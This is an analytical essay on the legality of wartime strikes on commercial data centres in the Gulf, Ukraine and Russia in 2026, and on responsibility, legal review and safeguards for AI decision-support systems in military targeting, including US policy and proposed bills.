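### The strikes of 2026

On 1 March, the day after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres and counts all three as targets. However, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon said the drone in Bahrain had landed near its facility, so Iran may have been aiming at something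 else there.

Russia began a series of strikes on Ukrainian data centres in late September, and Ukraine struck Russian ones in October.

| Dates in 2026 | Sites | Attacker's stated reason | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 March | Amazon, in the UAE and Bahrain | To identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work | Banking, payments, transport and deliveries disrupted; some data lost permanently |
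| From late September | Datagroup, Cosmonova, Kyivstar, Ukrtelecom and others, in Ukraine | They process intelligence and provide internet access for Ukraine's forces | Home internet and television broadcasts interrupted |
| 8–18 October | Three Yandex sites, one of Sberbank's and one serving VKontakte, in Russia | Retaliation for Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres | Cloud services, payments, taxis and deliveries disrupted; some court hearings postponed |

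The effects depended heavily on backups. When Russia damaged a Datagroup data centre in Kyiv on 25 September, the company kept all its services running from other sites. A Cosmonova centre hit the next day had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Many of these centres are in ordinary office buildings. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that the 25 September attack killed at least three people and injured seven.

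Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres but lost all or part of three to Ukrainian strikes in four days. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reports that Yandex's cloud business had about 64,000 customers, although the company has not revealed how many the strikes affected. Those affected included shops, internet providers and an online psychotherapy service. Yandex restored most key cloud services within days by using its other sites, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

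According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in September that it could not restore anything held only in one of its three UAE zones. Data held only in Bahrain was also lost. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones, more than the backup system was designed to withstand.

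### Whether military work runs in the building

In *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published by Just Security, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply the two-part test for a military objective (effective contribution and definite advantage) to the Gulf strikes. In their view, a data centre contributes to military action if it processes military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI, but not if it only stores personnel files for civilian officials with no military role.

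A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough to make an Amazon data centre a military objective, because the particular building attacked must be used for military work or be expected to be used for it. The Lieber Institute would examine a data centre's parts separately: the building and its cooling equipment, the servers and network, and the data and applications. On the prevailing view, though, using some of the servers for military work can make the whole building a military objective.

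An attacker needs evidence about the particular building before it strikes, though not certainty. Iranian state television reported that the Revolutionary Guards attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. If that was the real reason, the attack was unlawful, because an attacker has to establish a target's role first.

Evidence that a data centre is being used for military purposes is hard to get. An image-recognition program might identify a data centre from its cooling units and power supply, but a centre that runs a military program can look exactly like one that runs a shopping site. Buzatu points out that outsiders can rarely tell which data or programs a particular site is processing at a given time. Providers hide this information for security and commercial reasons, and it can change as work moves between sites. Accurate intelligence may be out of date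 a day later, with no visible sign of the change like the lorries and aerials that might show that a radar has moved.

Public evidence of military use of the Gulf sites is limited and indirect. American rules generally require contractors to keep government data in the United States or on Pentagon premises, so Klonowska and Schmitt doubt that the Amazon centres stored sensitive American data. They think that if American forces used the centres, it was more likely to run AI, because processing data close to the fighting reduces delay. The AI model Claude, which was part of Maven, relies mainly on Amazon's cloud, but that does not show that it ran in those buildings. Other countries' forces may also have used the centres.

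When doubt remains, the attacker must presume that the building is civilian. Buzatu accepts this rule but argues that treating every shared data centre as civilian would ignore real military use, and that treating every one as military would remove the presumption when it is most needed. The second error is more dangerous for civilians, since nearly any large provider might have a military customer. According to Just Security, how much doubt is acceptable depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. An attacker should therefore want stronger evidence for a data centre that serves thousands of organizations than for an isolated storage shed.

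### The Russian and Ukrainian justifications

Russia's Defence Ministry said the Ukrainian centres "process and transmit intelligence data" for Ukraine's armed forces. Any building that did so contributed to military action. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports that the ministry also claimed two centres supplied the armed forces with high-speed internet. That is a weaker reason for attacking them unless soldiers needed the connection for operations, such as controlling drones. The ministry joked that it had forced the soldiers into a "digital detox", which suggests inconvenience more than a military effect.

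In early October the ministry named four more centres, again saying that Ukraine's forces used them. *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats this claim without describing what any of the four did. Naming the buildings lets others check the claim but is not evidence for it.

President Zelensky gave a different kind of reason for Ukraine's attacks: "We always respond in kind." Retaliation does not make a data centre a military objective, so Ukraine would need to show that each centre had a military use. Yandex's Sasovo site, for example, housed two supercomputers for training AI models. Training a model for military use could count as a contribution to military action. But a computer that has finished training such a model no longer contributes if the model runs elsewhere and the army has no further plans for the computer.

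Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine four legal questions raised by Russia's and Ukraine's attacks. According to Коледа's *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* (2026), published on the pro-Russian site ANNA News, they think Ukraine's strikes may violate IHL because Ukraine has not shown that the centres had a military use. This summary omits their assessment of Russia's strikes, so it should not be read as support for Russia's position. The point about Ukraine is sound in itself, though Ukraine may have intelligence that it has not published.

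Others judge the attacks mainly by their effect. OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, predicts that strategists will come to regard data centres as effective and legitimate targets. He may well be right about what governments will do, but much of the damage observers describe is economic or concerns Russia's long-term position in AI, and a setback to a country's technology industry is not a definite military advantage.

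### What an attack gains if the work can move

Suppose an army runs a target-recommendation program in a commercial data centre and keeps a working copy in another country. If the copy can take over in five minutes, destroying the data centre would deprive the army of the program only for that long.

Klonowska and Schmitt argue in Just Security that when copies exist elsewhere, attacking one site still usually offers a definite military advantage, but only a limited one to weigh against the civilian harm. This seems too generous to the attacker when a copy takes over after five minutes. Lawyers would doubt the advantage of cutting power to a radar that has its own generators, and a program with a working copy is in much the same position. A five-minute interruption could still offer a definite advantage if the attacker timed the strike to blind an air-defence system while the attacking aircraft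 crossed the border.

The military advantage of attacking a data centre is greater when the enemy cannot easily replace the computing power. Data is easy to copy, but running a large AI model elsewhere requires suitable chips that are available. Yandex restored most cloud services in days, but experts expect it to struggle to replace its damaged AI chips because of a global shortage and sanctions. An attacker therefore needs to know what kind of computing the data centre is used for and how much spare capacity the enemy has.

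Backups can also make an attack more harmful to civilians than to the army. Suppose the same building serves 1,000 civilian organizations, 900 of which have copies of their data elsewhere. The strike interrupts the army's program for five minutes but permanently destroys the data of the other 100. To gain a greater military advantage, such as stopping the program for a month, the attacker would have to destroy the backup site too, which might also hold many of the 900 organizations' copies.

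### Lost services and lost data

If the building is a military objective, damage to the servers inside does not count on the whole-object view, even if some serve only civilians. On the ICRC's view, the attacker must count damage to servers it can identify as civilian. It must also consider a more limited attack, such as a cyber operation against the military servers or a strike on one part of the building.

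On both views, foreseeable harm to patients counts if a hospital loses their medication records and treats them wrongly. Difficulty in checking a bank balance does not count unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. Most of the disruption to taxis, parcels and court hearings in Russia would probably not count either, even though it affected far more people than the blast.

Lawyers disagree about cases in which an important system stops working but nobody is hurt. The ICRC, France, Germany and Japan accept that loss of functionality can count as harm even without physical damage, according to the Lieber Institute's 2024 *Ukraine Symposium* article on prosecuting cyberattacks as war crimes.

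The status of the data itself is also disputed. The proportionality rule covers damage to "civilian objects", and the drafters in 1977 had physical things in mind. *The Notion of 'Objects' during Cyber Operations* (Schmitt, 2015) defends the narrower reading, that data is generally not an object. Other scholars argue that "object" should include data, because deleting a land register or a tax archive can hurt a society as much as burning the paper version.

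Suppose a strike destroys a $10,000 server that held the only copy of a city's property records. On the narrower reading, the attacker counts at most the server as damage, while on the broader reading it also counts the records, which may take years to reconstruct. The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but it would need some limit, or every lost photograph and duplicate file would count as damage. A sensible limit would be to count data only when its owner has no usable copy.

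Civilian harm from an attack is harder to estimate in advance for a data centre than for a substation. Engineers can trace a power line to a hospital, but Klonowska and Schmitt note that outsiders can seldom learn which services a data centre hosts. To cover data centres, the dependency models used to forecast power cuts would need customer lists that providers keep secret. This secrecy protects customers from hackers but may also lead an attacker to underestimate how a strike would affect them. After the Gulf strikes, however, no attacker can plausibly claim to be surprised that bombing a large commercial data centre disrupts banking and payments.

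### The defender's duty to separate

A government that puts military work in a shared building also has duties. Article 58 of the Protocol requires parties to a conflict, as far as feasible, to move civilians and civilian objects under their control away from military objectives, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to take other necessary precautions against the effects of attacks. A similar customary rule binds states that have not joined the Protocol.

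Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways to apply this duty to data centres in Just Security:

- The armed forces can avoid centres that serve civilians. South Korea built a separate defence data centre, and North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services.
- They can use a commercial provider but keep military work in physically separate facilities. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centres for the Pentagon.
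- If they must share a building, they can choose one that does not support critical civilian services such as health or banking.

Separating military from civilian data has military disadvantages. Israel argues that large technology companies offer capabilities its own data centres cannot match. A dedicated military centre is also easier for the enemy to identify and, once identified, easier to attack lawfully. The duty to separate requires only feasible precautions, and governments may consider military needs when deciding what is feasible. A force with no realistic alternative to a shared centre has not necessarily breached that duty. A force is harder to excuse if it never looked for an alternative, or if it chose a shared site because the enemy would hesitate to attack a building that stores hospital records.

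Much of the work of protecting civilians has to happen before a war, because a government cannot build a second data centre in the week after an invasion. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the later risk to civilians. Buzatu urges governments to stop using large commercial clouds as the default home for sensitive military AI when the same sites support important civilian services.

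A defence ministry would need to know which buildings run its programs, including the backup sites. Its contracts would have to bar the provider from automatically moving military work into a building that holds medical records, because separating the two protects people only if it continues after the contract is signed. Where an ally's forces use the centre, as American forces may have done in the Gulf, the host government can help by influencing where companies build, and the ally can help by controlling where its own programs run.

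Article 58 binds states, not companies, so governments would have to impose most of these measures through contracts and regulation. Companies could still offer separate military sites and make distant backups the default for hospitals and public services. Some have instead shifted the risk to their customers. After the October strikes, Yandex changed its terms to exclude liability for outages caused by drone attacks and advised customers not to rely only on its sites for recovery.

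Distant backups may be the most useful precaution, because they help even if the attacker ignores the law or the government fails to separate its military programs from civilian ones. Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in other European countries, which has limited the damage from Russian strikes. Russia requires companies to store data within the country, where Ukrainian drones can reach it. A government that wants data kept at home in peacetime could still allow hospitals and banks to keep an encrypted copy abroad.

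## Responsibility and proposed safeguards

Suppose a program wrongly labels a substation as an enemy radar's power supply, and an air force destroys it as a result, leaving a town without water for a month. No court can try the program, so responsibility has to fall on the state, the people who planned and approved the strike or, more doubtfully, the company that built the software. Just Security points out that existing rules on responsibility apply with or without AI. They are harder to apply when bad data, a user's error and weak oversight all contributed to the harm.

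### The state

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Customary law contains a similar rule. Establishing the state's responsibility does not require proof that a particular officer meant to break the law. For the substation, it would be enough to show that the air force skipped a feasible check, such as asking an engineer what the substation supplied. The state is responsible even if it bought the program from a company, because its air force carried out the attack.

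If an air force took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, many lawyers would say that it broke no rule. Disputes will therefore often be about whether it took those precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force cannot use a lack of time for verification as an excuse if it chose the AI-enabled method that shortened that time.

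Enforcement is weak because international courts can usually hear a claim against a state only if that state has agreed. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission could rule on an attack on a power station because both governments had agreed to create the commission.

### When a disproportionate attack is a crime

Criminal liability requires more proof. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), launching an attack in a conflict between states is a war crime if the attacker knows that the incidental harm will be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated".

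The Rome Statute adds the words "clearly" and "overall" to the proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I. "Clearly" means that an attack can be unlawful without being criminal. Experts in the 2019 survey would have divided over an attack on a headquarters that killed 200 civilians, so a court would probably hesitate to convict someone for such an attack. "Overall" lets a defendant count advantages that arise later or elsewhere, if they were foreseeable.

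The prosecutor must also prove what the defendant knew when launching the attack, and carelessness is not enough. The court's *Elements of Crimes*, which helps judges apply the treaty, adds that the defendant must have made a value judgment about whether the harm was excessive, based on the information available at the time. Under a strict reading, judges would have to acquit a commander who never considered the question. Under a looser reading, they can infer the judgment from the facts the commander knew. The looser reading seems better, because otherwise refusing to think about civilians would be a defence.

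The mislabelled substation raises a different charge, that of intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object. An honest belief that the substation powered a radar defeats that charge, even if the belief was unreasonable. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a stricter standard in the Galić case, where it accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

The ICC's jurisdiction is also limited. The court could issue warrants over the strikes on Ukraine's grid because Ukraine had accepted its jurisdiction. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members, so the court has no jurisdiction over strikes inside Iran unless Iran accepts it or the UN Security Council refers the case.

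### How software affects the proof

Targeting software can divide knowledge among several people so that none of them knows enough to be guilty. Suppose an engineer knew that the program flagged many civilian facilities, an analyst knew that the report linking a substation to a radar was two years old, and the commander saw only the label "military use: yes". Together they knew enough to stop the attack, but a prosecutor can't attribute their combined knowledge to the commander.

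The same program may also keep better evidence than a paper process. If a log shows that the commander opened a forecast of 29 days without water for 80,000 people, and then rejected an option that would have cut the power for six hours, it is hard to deny that the commander foresaw the harm. A log can also clear an officer by showing that the forecast was wrong and that the officer had no reason to doubt it.

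The case is harder when a commander knows the program's error rate. In the earlier example, the software flagged 670 facilities and 490 of the flags were wrong. A commander who knows this and attacks one flagged facility without further checks knows that it is probably civilian, which looks more like recklessness than the knowledge the Rome Statute requires. A commander who knows this and attacks all 670 is practically certain to hit civilian objects, even without knowing which ones they are. A prosecutor could then argue much more strongly that the commander intended the result, or at least that the attacks were indiscriminate.

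### Commanders and developers

Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can also be guilty of crimes committed by subordinates under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than knowledge, so a commander who ignored repeated reports of false targets might seem an obvious defendant.

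Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If everyone below the commander honestly believed the program's output was correct, they may not have committed one, and the program itself is not a subordinate. The commander might still face military discipline for neglecting a duty, and the state would still be responsible for the failure to verify the target.

The case against a developer is weaker still. The ICC tries people, not companies, and its rule on assistance generally requires that the helper acted in order to facilitate the crime. An engineer who sells targeting software hoping it works well has no such purpose. Other international tribunals have required only that the helper knew their actions would assist a crime. That standard could cover an engineer who kept maintaining a system after learning that its users were deliberately attacking waterworks.

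Victims might try a civil claim instead. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from many claims over defective designs. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. A developer that hid a test showing that its program confused pumping stations with weapons sites would therefore have a weaker defense than one that disclosed it.

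### Legal review before use

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds only parties to the Protocol. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A state does not have to publish the result of its review.

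The Protocol does not define "means" or "method", so lawyers disagree about whether the article covers an AI decision support system (AI-DSS). On a narrow view, it does not cover a program that only gives advice, because the program itself injures nobody and a rule that required its review would also require review of maps and spreadsheets. On a broader view, a force that lets software nominate hundreds of targets a day has changed how it fights, so the software is part of a new method.

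Whether software needs a weapons review should probably depend on what it does. Software that searches an archive doesn't need one, but software that nominates targets, ranks them or estimates civilian harm influences attacks enough to justify one. Even on a narrow view of which software requires review, commanders need to know how reliable such software is. Human Rights Watch argues that the duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm assume that an attacker can foresee how its systems will perform.

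A review confined to whether the software *could* be used lawfully would be of little use, since almost any advisory program could be. For infrastructure, it would need to include tests such as these:

| Test | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Run the program in a region where few facilities have a military use | Most of its recommendations are wrong despite high overall accuracy |
| Include waterworks and substations near bases that serve only civilians | It treats being near a base as proof of military use |
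| Combine a new image with a two-year-old report | It presents old evidence as current |
| Compare its forecasts with past power cuts | It misses harm outside the blast area |
| Give reviewers files with important facts missing, at wartime pace | They approve targets without asking what the facility supplies |

The force would have to repeat the tests after major updates and before using the program in another country, because data from one conflict may not apply well to the next. Simulations also show only some of the ways a system might fail.

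Independent weapons testing in the United States is becoming less visible to the public. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon has also cut its independent weapons testing office. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, while critics warn that they could lead to costly mistakes.

### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is a record of what information the program used and displayed, the date of each piece of evidence, and who changed an object's protected status and why. A reviewer could then notice that the evidence linking a substation to a radar was two years old, or that officials had removed a prison's protection only days before a strike, though the record can prevent harm only if someone reads it before the attack. Software can log most of this automatically. The main objections are secrecy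 and the risk that officers will write less if they expect investigators to read the record.

*Up-to-date no-strike data* would include places such as the houses that Mosul's residents turned into clinics. Palantir's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that reports from aid workers, news organizations and social media could supplement the official list, although there are too many to search by hand in time. Keeping the list up to date takes constant work, and phone-location data can expose civilians to surveillance. Planners may also treat a facility's absence from the list as permission to attack it. Each infrastructure entry should include what the facility supplies and when someone last checked the information.

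A *map of civilian dependence* would show, for example, that a substation supplies a hospital 30 kilometres away. Its most serious drawback is that an attacker could also use it to find the substation whose loss would hurt civilians most. Armed forces should therefore restrict access to the map and keep its civilian data out of any score for military value.

*Senior approval* for dual-use targets would make one identifiable person responsible and could stop a strike that a hurried staff had let through, but it can be slow. Retired general David Deptula told the magazine that planners fighting the Islamic State group in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target. He also said that restrictive rules had made the United States miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Delay is a strong objection when the target can move, but a much weaker one when it is a power station.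 A bigger problem is that senior approval offers little protection when the pressure to attack infrastructure comes from the top, as it did when President Trump threatened Iran's power stations.

*Assessment after strikes* would find errors that earlier checks missed. For a substation, analysts would have to record not only whether the transformers burned but also which services failed, for how long, and who fell ill. This needs staff and information from the ground, which may be scarce during a war. Such assessments can also help victims get compensation. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett argue in *From Promise to Peril* (2026) that the American retreat from this work has left victims without access to repair and amends.

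*Suspension after grave harm* would stop a program from repeating an error while investigators look for its cause. At the Iran war's early pace of about 340 targets a day, if 2 percent of the targets relied on a faulty database, it would cause about seven wrong strikes a day, or 68 during a ten-day inquiry. Commanders could object that a pause would endanger their troops, that analysts working by hand might make more mistakes, or that an enemy could fake an incident to trigger a pause. These objections are weaker if the suspension covers only recommendations to attack infrastructure and leaves tools such as missile warnings running.

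Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have put safeguards in place. This moratorium would prevent errors that suspending a system after the fact could only stop from recurring. But it would also take away tools that might improve an analyst's work, and it would not restrain a government that chose to attack civilian infrastructure without AI.

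### Reforms to information and law

Hathaway and colleagues end their article on dual-use targeting with proposals for reform. Khan, a journalist, took no part in that section, so the proposals are Hathaway's and Revkin's.

Hathaway and Revkin first want the Pentagon to learn more about civilian life through household surveys, satellite data and reports from humanitarian groups. American forces now learn about it largely from the air, whereas in Vietnam and Iraq the government also surveyed the population. They point out that outside researchers have produced open-source evidence detailed enough to support ICC arrest warrants. They also want models of what happens when civilians lose a bridge or power station for a long time, and fuller public descriptions of what American forces hit.

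The Pentagon had planned some of these safeguards. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm led to "civilian environment teams" of intelligence staff, civil engineers and specialists in infrastructure and urban systems. But under a 2023 Pentagon instruction, the department considers a broader range of indirect effects only "as a matter of DOD policy", so it remains free to ignore them later.

Hathaway and Revkin then ask states and the ICRC to clarify the law in three ways:

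- The loss of an object's civilian use should count in the proportionality judgment.
- Objects that only sustain a war, such as banks and most of the oil industry, should not be military objectives.
- Planners should count foreseeable reverberating effects, and the harm that accumulates over many attacks.

The first change would settle what a developer has to include in a harm estimate, at least for states that accepted it. The second would bring the United States into line with most other states. But Hathaway and Revkin say an object must make a "direct" contribution to military action, and Article 52's definition does not contain that word. They would still allow attacks on fuel stored for military use, but a strict reading of "direct" could protect a railway that carries an army's supplies.

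The third safeguard is the most useful for electricity networks and the hardest to apply. In the earlier example of a city that can manage with six of its ten substations, planners who kept a running total of the damage would see before the fourth strike that it would remove the last spare capacity. They would still have to decide how much of a later blackout to attribute to each strike.

The states whose practice these clarifications would change, the United States above all, are also the least likely to accept them.

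### American civilian-protection policy

Congress requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training, research and data on reducing civilian harm. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement to run the centre, but both requirements remain in force.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined the 2022 action plan, which has 11 objectives. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven and partly completed four. Progress then stalled or went backwards, and by the end of September the department had not fully met any of them. The committee overseeing the work had stopped meeting. The army had stopped paying for a data system on civilian harm that was due in October 2025 and that the centre needed for three of its nine legal purposes.

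Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* describes the findings as violations of law. The inspector general was more cautious, writing that the department "may not comply" with its policy and lacks the people and tools to comply fully. The Joint Staff said the department was still meeting its legal requirements. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan.

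Senior commanders had opposed the deepest cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, describes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's early 2025 poll of senior commanders. Nine preferred to cut 65 percent of the staff and keep the programme working, and two wanted to keep all of it. US Central Command warned that cuts would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification". The command had 16 civilian-protection staff and said it needed at least nine, but had one when the Iran war began. Across the department, civilian-protection staff had fallen from just under 200 to about two dozen.

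Some senators have asked whether the cuts contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a larger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran or Yemen. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's civilian harm assessments until the Pentagon pushed him out, told The Intercept that the department keeps the centre open mostly so it can claim to follow the law. Bryant has an obvious grievance, but the inspector general's findings also show that the centre lacked the means to do much of its job.

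The programme may partly recover. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed rebuilding it with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the army to the Joint Staff. The proposal was still pending in late August. Before the cuts, the whole programme cost about $80 million a year, a tiny part of the defence budget.

### Questions and bills in Congress

Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". That statement does not address how much AI shapes the decisions people make. According to a May CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, American law makes commanders responsible for targeting but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

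Ten Democratic lawmakers sent Hegseth 20 questions about the civilian-protection cuts, with answers due by 9 July. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The most revealing question about infrastructure would be how often American software has wrongly identified a civilian facility as having a military use, and how the Pentagon knows this.

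Senators also introduced six bills on military AI in May and June. Just Security compares them:

| Bill | Sponsors | Relevant provision |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Sorts AI capabilities by how much human judgment they need |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Operators assess whether outputs comply with the law; tests include realistic numbers of civilians |
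| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Error rates of systems that use force must not exceed those of trained people |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Uncertain or unusual outputs get extra human review |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Training and design must help commanders understand a system |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | The Pentagon studies how AI affects people's skills and performance |

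The first two bills deal mainly with weapons, so they might not cover a program that only recommends targets. None of the bills fully defines meaningful human control or specifies how much time a reviewer needs. Slotkin's error limit also does not account for the number of targets. If analysts and software both get one target in ten wrong, analysts who produce 50 targets a day make five errors, while software that produces 500 makes 50.

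The House Armed Services Committee took a more direct approach in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The draft would have the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This could bring target selection under formal rules. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, report that by mid-October the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill. Neither version was law by early December.

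### United Nations talks

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A new agreement limited to autonomous weapons would not cover a program that proposes a substation as a target for a person to approve.

A separate process under General Assembly resolution 80/58 covers AI decision-support systems. As part of it, governments, companies and civil-society groups held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch wrote a briefing for that meeting that covered only software that supports decisions on the use of force. It asked states to discuss how the rules on precautions apply to such software and to develop shared practices for testing and legal review.

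No treaty specifically regulates AI decision-support systems, and informal exchanges do not create binding rules, so the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions govern their use. Governments have endorsed several political declarations on military AI, but Human Rights Watch criticizes these for using abstract language about "responsibility" that can obscure duties states already have.
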